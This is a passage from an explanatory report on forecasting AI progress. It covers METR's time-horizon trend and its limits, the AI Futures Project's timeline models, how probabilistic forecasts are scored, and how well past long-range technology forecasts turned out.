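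Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against the models' release dates. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Growth has since been faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

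A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

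### Where the measure is weak

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models precisely. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it introduced in January 2026, and METR (2026) had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 61. At the old rate of one doubling every 207 days from o3, the horizon would have been about five hours, just below the interval. Understanding AI reports that David Rein, a METR researcher, has warned that such scores are "extremely noisy". The trend is more reliable than any one model's score, because a task that is unexpectedly easy for one model is usually easy for the others too, which shifts all the scores together.

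The human times depend on who does the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and that AI performance matched the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the sample of human testers was small and biased, and that the tasks were so contrived that it is hard to say what the graph measures.

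Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 may have been rapid because models were passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder. Nobody can yet tell whether difficulty rises slowly or steeply with length among tasks lasting months.

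METR began to deal with some of these problems in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

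### From a horizon to a date

To turn the trend into a forecast, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon AI needs to match human work. In spring 2026, the highest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose that AI could replace a company's programmers once this horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is about 645 times longer, or 9.3 doublings.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
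|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |
| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 44 months | 76 months |

With the one-year requirement, the date is around mid-2029 at the faster rate and autumn 2031 at the slower one. Tripling the requirement adds only 7 to 11 months, while the choice of doubling time changes the date by more than two years. The starting point has little effect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rounds Mythos Preview's horizon up to four hours, which would make the dates less than three months earlier.

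All of this assumes a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, the one-year horizon would arrive after 25 months and the three-year horizon only two months later. Any horizon, however long, would arrive within 40 months. Forecasters call such growth superexponential, and whether to expect it is one of the main disagreements among people who use METR's data. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind. But a slight acceleration would be hard to detect in such noisy measurements and would change the forecast a great deal.

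### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project combines these ideas in a simulation. Like Davidson's model, the simulation tracks effective compute and lets AI speed up its own development. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that programs so well that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automated coding speeds up research, and the simulation continues to the superhuman AI researcher and beyond. Since August 2026, the simulation has also included the delay before a better algorithm helps, because somebody must first train a new model with it. This makes extremely fast take-offs less likely.

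The original version used METR's time horizon to set the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, but the modellers had to guess the required horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his guess from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. In the simple calculation above, those two changes reduce the wait from 60 months to 37.

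Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that this method has "huge weaknesses". They are unsure what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to use *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. A simplified version has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were:

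- a present uplift of 2, meaning that engineers work twice as fast with AI
- a doubling of the excess every five months
- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The answer is May 2028.

The weakest input is now the present uplift from AI rather than the threshold. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that may have drawn people who expected little help from AI. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' estimates averaged 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. The growth rate comes largely from the same kind of survey. Employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half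 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. They argue that even if enthusiastic employees exaggerate, a constant exaggeration would leave the growth rate about the same. That is reasonable if the employees' enthusiasm has not grown.

The other new input is AI companies' revenue, which reflects how useful customers find AI's work, whatever the benchmarks show. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and its coding agent alone reached $2.5 billion nine months after release. But revenue also depends on prices and competition, and much of it comes from uses other than programming.

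The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging, but the three results are not independent evidence.

The same three people chose the inputs for all of these forecasts, and those inputs all go into the same simulation. The individual forecasts are also very wide. Lifland's 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Objections to the extrapolations

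Critics most often object that benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, while real work involves other people, limited resources and unwritten goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. But performance on those tasks was improving about as fast as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. If that holds for real jobs, messiness would delay the date when AI matches human work but wouldn't change the rate of improvement.

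Naam argues that the trend is different too, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend gives lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose times are used, since OpenAI's researchers know their own code and METR's contractors were new to theirs. If the researchers were ten times faster, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues measured, a three- to fourfold gap would remain.

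Even the whole 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Five months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement. But if the slower growth continues through 2027, the dates in the table above will be much too early for real research work. Other tests also suggest that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

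The modellers admit that their thresholds are guesses. Their best defence is that, because growth is exponential, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of three shifts the forecast by less than a year. This holds only if a long enough time horizon on the measured tasks would mean that AI can match human work. A model could reach a horizon of several work-years on well-specified programming and still be poor at deciding what to program, which is the kind of weakness that METR's November tasks exposed.

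The trend could also slow. Horizons have grown while developers were rapidly increasing the computation they used, and they cannot multiply their spending every year for ever. METR replies that its data show no sign of a slowdown, but past data cannot rule out a limit that nobody has reached. The AI Futures Project instead expects the trend to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. After METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance below 50%, because small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date a lot.

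## How a forecast about AI is scored

Forecasters who predict when AI will reach a milestone usually give probabilities, so a single outcome can't settle who is the better forecaster. Events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Scoring rules, which meteorologists first devised to judge weather forecasts, measure how much an outcome counts for or against each forecaster.

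### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. "AI will soon do most programming" has none of these. A scorable version might be a 20% chance that METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 100 hours for some AI model by the end of 2027.

Even this version has gaps. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it might never publish a figure of 100 hours, even if models reach it. It might also replace its tasks. The guidelines for question writers in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore require the exact conditions, the date, the source that will settle the question and the format of the answer. Forecasters also have to read these rules closely. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution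 for AI Evaluation* (2026) warns them that newspapers sometimes print a number very different from the one in the resolution criteria.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people post forecasts, shows why a score equal to the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened is not proper. If you correctly believe that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six, you would average 0.72 points by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

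The best-known proper rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted to stop meteorologists from "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. For a yes-or-no question, the modern version is:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Brier's original score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it is twice as large. Some newer results use a "Brier Index", which runs from 0 to 100% and puts coin-flip guessing at 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that this conversion doesn't change the rankings.

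The main alternative is the log score:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score is never above 0 for a yes-or-no question, and higher is better. Many statisticians reverse the sign so that lower is better, as with the Brier score.

Suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, gave an event chances of 2% and 9%.

| | Ana (2%) | Ben (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 |
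| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.0081 |
| Log score if the event happens | −3.91 | −2.41 |
| Log score if it doesn't | −0.02 | −0.09 |

If the event happens, both forecasters score badly, but Ben scores less badly than Ana. Their log scores differ by 1.50, which is the logarithm of 4.5, because Ben gave the event 4.5 times the probability that Ana did. Any difference between two log scores can be converted into odds this way, whereas a Brier difference of 0.13 has no such direct meaning.

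The log score also penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can make up for, so Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that even unlimited data would not remove such differences. For AI forecasts, the choice of score matters most for events that forecasters consider very unlikely. If such an event happens, the Brier score is nearly the same for a forecaster who gave it 2% and one who gave it 0.1%, though the first thought it 20 times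 as likely. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the log score.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, an analyst collects all of a forecaster's predictions near some probability *p* and compares *p* with the share that came true:

(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) ÷ *n* ≈ *p*

If a forecaster has given 30% to a hundred events, about thirty of them should happen.

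Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves as pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated. Yet the second forecast is clearly more useful, and it gets a better log score, totalling −3.2 over the hundred questions against −5.6 for the first.

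### Forecasts of dates and quantities

Many AI forecasts spread probability over a range of dates or numbers. The usual score for these is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

For a forecast of a date, *F*(*x*) is the probability that the event will have happened by date *x*, and *y* is the date it happens. The term **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. CRPS is therefore the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by *x*?", added up over every possible *x*.

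The score is in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who names a single date with complete certainty gets a score equal to the error, so a two-year miss scores 2. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the next ten years scores 1.73 if the event happens in two years, which is better than a certain forecast that misses by two years.

The log score also works for dates if the forecaster provides a probability density, which shows how concentrated the probability is around each date. Du prefers the log score to CRPS because CRPS gives better scores to outcomes near the forecast's median, even if the forecaster put little probability there. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive by 2028 or after 2040, and almost rules out the years between. If it arrived in 2034, CRPS would give them one of the best scores available.

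### Why one question proves little

Ben's better score is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. Each time a similar event doesn't happen, Ana gains 0.07 on Ben in log score, so about 20 non-events would cancel out his lead. If such events happen less than about 4.7% of the time, Ana's 2% is the better forecast in the long run. Real forecasters have been in a similar position. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance, while domain experts gave it 8.6%.

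Luck can strongly affect a forecaster's score even over dozens of questions. In 2023, Metaculus analysed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which its users' combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. The analysts then simulated the outcomes many times, assuming that each forecast probability was exactly right. In almost a quarter of the simulations, the score was still worse than 0.207.

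That simulation also assumed that the questions were independent. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that log scores from different questions can be added because the probabilities of independent events multiply. If Ben gave each of ten independent events a 9% chance, Ana gave each 2%, and all ten happened, the evidence would favour Ben by 4.5 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 million to one. If one cause determined all ten outcomes, the evidence would favour him by only 4.5 to one.

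Questions about AI progress are less independent than they look. A better training method, or a jump in spending on computation, can raise scores on many benchmarks within months. Someone who expected rapid progress in general would then be right about all of them. Ten correct forecasts about ten benchmarks may therefore reflect a single good judgement about AI or a single lucky guess.

Contests with correlated questions also reward gambling. If one unknown affects most of the questions, a forecaster can pick one possibility, answer everything as though it were certain, and come first if it turns out to be true. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was right. The top forecaster on a leaderboard may therefore be overconfident and lucky. Metaculus gives strongly correlated questions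 less weight in its tournaments, which helps if the organisers notice the correlation.

A more reliable test would cover several separate periods and many kinds of question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard question formats and resolution criteria.

### Forecasts that have not fallen due

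Most forecasts about AGI concern dates still years away. They can't receive a final score yet, but each passing year provides some evidence.

Suppose that Clara gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and David gave it 4%, using the same definition, and that the year ends without it. Clara had given this outcome a probability of 0.60 and David 0.96. These numbers are the *likelihoods* of what happened under each forecast. Someone who started with even odds between the two forecasts should now give Clara's

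0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.96) = 0.38

and David's 0.62. The odds have moved from 50–50 to about 38–62, which is a modest change. If AGI had arrived, the likelihoods would have been 0.40 and 0.04, and the odds would have moved to 91–9 in Clara's favour. The arrival of AGI would be strong evidence because David had almost ruled it out. Its absence is weak evidence because Clara had considered that the more likely outcome as well.

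The log score gives the same answer. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to score a forecast when the event has not happened by a cut-off date. With the sign used here, the score is ln(1 − *F*), where *F* is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by then. Clara scores −0.51 and David −0.04. This comparison doesn't require either of them to be right, and *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) uses the same log ratio to compare two forecasting systems without assuming that either is true.

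An outcome can help show which of two forecasts is better only if they gave it different probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares two forecasts by the difference between their scores, which is zero if both gave the same probability. If Clara and David had both given a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, its failure to arrive by then would be no reason to trust one over the other, even if Clara's median was 2029 and David's was 2060. *AI 2027* and the normal technology view give similar probabilities to most near-term events, so those events will provide little evidence about which is more accurate.

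Clara must also revise her forecast as time passes. Suppose she had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 70% chance by the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without AGI, only the other 60% of her forecast is still possible, and half of that falls between 2027 and 2030. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 should therefore drop to 50%, unless she has learned something else. If she still says 70%, she has in effect become more optimistic. A forecaster whose median moves a little later every year may therefore be reasoning correctly.

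Grading only the events that have already happened produces a misleading record. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 machine parts and several forecasters who predicted when each part would fail. They designed one forecaster to have the best information and use it perfectly. But when they graded only the parts that failed in the first four months, about 21% of them, a forecaster who always predicted failure too early scored better than this one. Including the surviving parts, scored as having lasted at least until the cut-off, corrected the ranking.

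Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the same problem in real data. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve as "yes" at any time before the deadline but as "no" only in 2030. In a sample of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Forecasts of AI milestones are especially prone to this bias. Counting the milestones that AI has already passed, but leaving out those with later deadlines that it hasn't, exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI.

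The simplest remedy is to grade only questions whose original deadline has passed. Lehmann prefers asking forecasters for a probability for each year, so that analysts can score a long-range forecast at any point.

### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.10 could be good or bad, depending on the questions. A forecaster who knows the exact probability *p* of an event and states it averages a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. People who answer easy questions therefore get better scores, so only forecasters who answered the same questions can be compared directly.

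A *baseline* is a forecast that anyone could make for the same questions by following a mechanical rule. Brier used one in 1950. On today's scale, ten real rain forecasts scored about 0.10. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.21. The difference between the two scores is a measure of the forecaster's skill.

The weakest baseline is to treat every outcome as equally likely. In the 2023 analysis, the combined Metaculus forecast beat this baseline on 88 AI questions about dates and quantities, with a rescaled CRPS of 0.096 against 0.172. It won by less in a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that about 70% of the forecasts there beat the baseline. The size of the advantage is more informative than how often it occurs, because even a perfect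 forecast of the sum of two dice beats the baseline only two times in three, as Muehlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, pointed out.

For AI, two stronger baselines are "no change", which assumes that the latest value will persist, and trend extrapolation, which assumes that it will keep growing at its past rate. METR's time horizon shows why both are useful. Starting from o3 in April 2025, the forecast for February 2026 was 110 minutes under "no change" and about five hours under the old trend. The measured value was about 12 hours. A forecast of three hours would have correctly predicted rapid progress and beaten "no change", but it would have been less accurate than extrapolating the trend.

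Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the past trend, are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament did not outperform either rule on the 38 questions that had resolved. The median of all their forecasts did better. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Neither rule helps much with an event that has no past values, such as the arrival of AGI.

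The analyst must also choose the trend before seeing the result. The trend across METR's whole series gives a much later date for any given time horizon than the trend over the past two years, so an analyst who chooses between them afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

### How scoring goes wrong

The easiest way to produce a good record is to choose which predictions to grade. People remember the bold ones that came true, and journalists write about events that happened rather than the many that didn't. The same selection distorts tests of AI forecasters, because researchers often write the questions afterwards from news stories. Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A fair record includes every forecast a person made within a stated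 period.

Vague wording, such as "AGI by 2027" with no definition of AGI, lets both sides claim they were right. Even a precisely worded question can be settled incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% in one set of questions that software settled automatically. If such errors are common, a forecaster can improve their log score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when near-certainty is justified.

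Forecasters who grade themselves decide what counts as close enough. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 of its 69 predictions as hits, or 57% if its 13 "partials" get half credit, and advises readers to treat those partials "with appropriate suspicion". A hit rate is also weak evidence of skill if the predictions came without probabilities, since anyone can raise it by making safer predictions.

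Replacing a benchmark can leave no usable way to score an old forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both its original tasks and the suite it introduced in January 2026. On average, a tenfold difference between models on the old tasks became about a 16-fold difference on the new ones, though the uncertainty ran from about 10 to 25. No fixed correction can therefore convert an old time horizon into a new one. Costa estimates that METR would need to test about 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift. The problem affects much of the evidence, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample came from METR's newer suite. A forecasting question should specify which version it uses and how the forecast will be scored if that version is no longer available.

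Confusing a most likely date with a median can make a forecaster seem to have changed their mind when they haven't. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland complained that several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 instead would have made the delay at least a year longer. Medians are also easier to score. Forecasters who state their true median get the smallest average error in years, but Taggart and colleagues note that no scoring rule rewards forecasters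 in the same way for stating their true most likely date.

Some questions can't be settled by measurement, so the organisers rely on somebody's later judgement. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Such a forecast depends on beliefs about both AI and Bostrom. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will exist by then, and a 50% chance that Bostrom would say so if it did, should answer 10%.

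A panel vote reduces the effect of one person's quirks but has the same flaw. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has already had a dispute over a question that asked what share of its members would later choose each of three scenarios. Voters may also raise their standards as they get used to what AI can do, or interpret the same definition differently from the forecasters. Organisers can reduce these problems by fixing the wording and the list of voters in advance, and by asking separately what AI will be able to do and how the panel will vote.

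## How long-range forecasts of other technologies turned out

Nobody can yet check forecasts about AI in the 2040s, but several researchers have checked forecasts that experts made in the 1960s about the year 2000. In most of their samples, fewer than half of the predictions came true. Accuracy varied greatly by field and was highest in computing.

### The hit rates

The most famous sample comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It lists a hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that each expert rated every prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?" (short for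 "What were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best grade, or higher. The experts gave top ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, later regraded the list and tried to grade strictly.

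Three years before Kahn and Wiener's book, Gordon and Helmer published a long-range forecast for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the reasons behind the more extreme answers, and then answer again. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded 61 of the RAND forecasts and 374 more from 15 other documents, most by public bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. A predicted date could be off by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1964 for 1984 passed if the event happened between 1978 and 1990.

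Holden Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction and ignored their novels (Karnofsky 2022, *The track record of futurists seems fine*). Arb gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong.

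Two other studies cover earlier and later periods. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checks American predictions about technology and its effects. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports experts' assessments of 1990s predictions about the weapons of 2020.

| Forecasts | Grader | Share right |
|---|---|---|
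| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | Albright's panel | about 45% |
| The same list | Hines | 49%, and another 25% close |
| 61 from the RAND study | Mullins | 18% |
| 435 from 16 documents, including RAND's | Mullins | 35% |
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | under 50%, including those still being fulfilled |
| 1990s forecasts of military technology | Kott and Perconti | average accuracy of 76% |
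| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Arb Research | about half for Asimov and Clarke, 35% for Heinlein |

Mullins's table gives the RAND study's accuracy as 16%, but 11 correct forecasts out of 61 is 18%. The military forecasts stand out for their accuracy, perhaps because weapons take so long to develop that many of those in use in 2020 were already being designed in the 1990s.

### Why the hit rates are hard to interpret

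A hit rate of 45% means little without knowing how confident the forecasters were, and Kahn and Wiener gave some indication. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, which would make them very overconfident. Someone who gave every item a 90% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but finds it less likely. Kahn and Wiener also included a second list of "less likely" innovations, to which they gave chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were more likely than that.

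Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts, for seven reasons. One is that most of them give no indication of confidence. Another is vagueness. The RAND experts expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached those numbers in different decades. They also predicted "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although doctors had been vaccinating people against individual diseases for decades. Mullins's researchers assumed they must be misreading this forecast. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because hardly any organisation planned to check the results.

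Graders disagree even about fairly clear predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in an article by Asimov. The model and Arb picked out ten predictions in common and gave seven of them the same score. Futurists who grade their own work report higher accuracy than outside panels do. Hines reports 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%.

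Mullins's data don't support the study's headline finding that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. Mullins estimated that random guesses would be right 21% of the time, but the forecasts from expert panels, nearly all of them RAND's, were right only 17% of the time after Mullins removed a few outliers. The statistical test checked whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and 58 expert forecasts were too few to show that, so the result is no evidence that the experts did better than chance. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

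Without a baseline, readers have to judge how hard the predictions were, and they reach opposite conclusions. Karnofsky thinks the science-fiction writers did fine. Asimov in particular got about half of his predictions right with little apparent effort, and many of them were detailed and far from obvious. Karnofsky argues that people who forecast transformative AI today deserve to be taken more seriously because they work much harder at it. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* reports that Luu, a programmer, graded a different set of futurists and judged their overall record to be quite bad. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu writes that the people who did poorly tended to apply a few big ideas, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, to every subject, which made their predictions less accurate even when the ideas were correct. They also rarely examined their past mistakes.

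More effort may help, but expertise apparently did little to make forecasts more accurate among the Americans in Wise's sample. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the specific field was unrelated to it.

### Which forecasts did better

Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication to be correct. In each of the other eight fields, including medicine, materials and aerospace, it judged about 50% or less to be correct. Albright attributes the difference to computers and communications equipment, which were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967 and kept doing so.

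Simply extending trends would have failed in most fields. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that materials, transport and medicines had also been improving rapidly. Anyone who had projected their pace forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones as a similar example, because their success surprised even some of the people who promoted them. In 1966, it was hard to know which trends would last.

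The largest comparison of forecasting methods was for the US defence department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that Mullins's team extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents in 2012 and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than opinion-based ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest.

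Mullins's 2018 study provides weaker support for these conclusions than it seems to. Only about a third of the events that expert panels predicted had happened at all, compared with two thirds of those predicted from quantitative trends, so experts did not have the advantage Fye and colleagues found. The quantitative forecasts were right 48% of the time, the best result for any method with a reasonable sample. But half of the correct ones came from a single NASA document, and without it the rate falls to 37%, about the same as for forecasts that used models.

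The 2018 study also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten. This is partly because the grading rule was more lenient with longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as correct, and a 30-year forecast could miss by nine.

Dates were hard to predict. When events forecast by expert panels did happen, they missed the predicted date by ten years on average. Across all methods, 236 of the 423 forecast events had happened, and these came early about as often as late. This comparison leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts, because the events they predicted had not happened.

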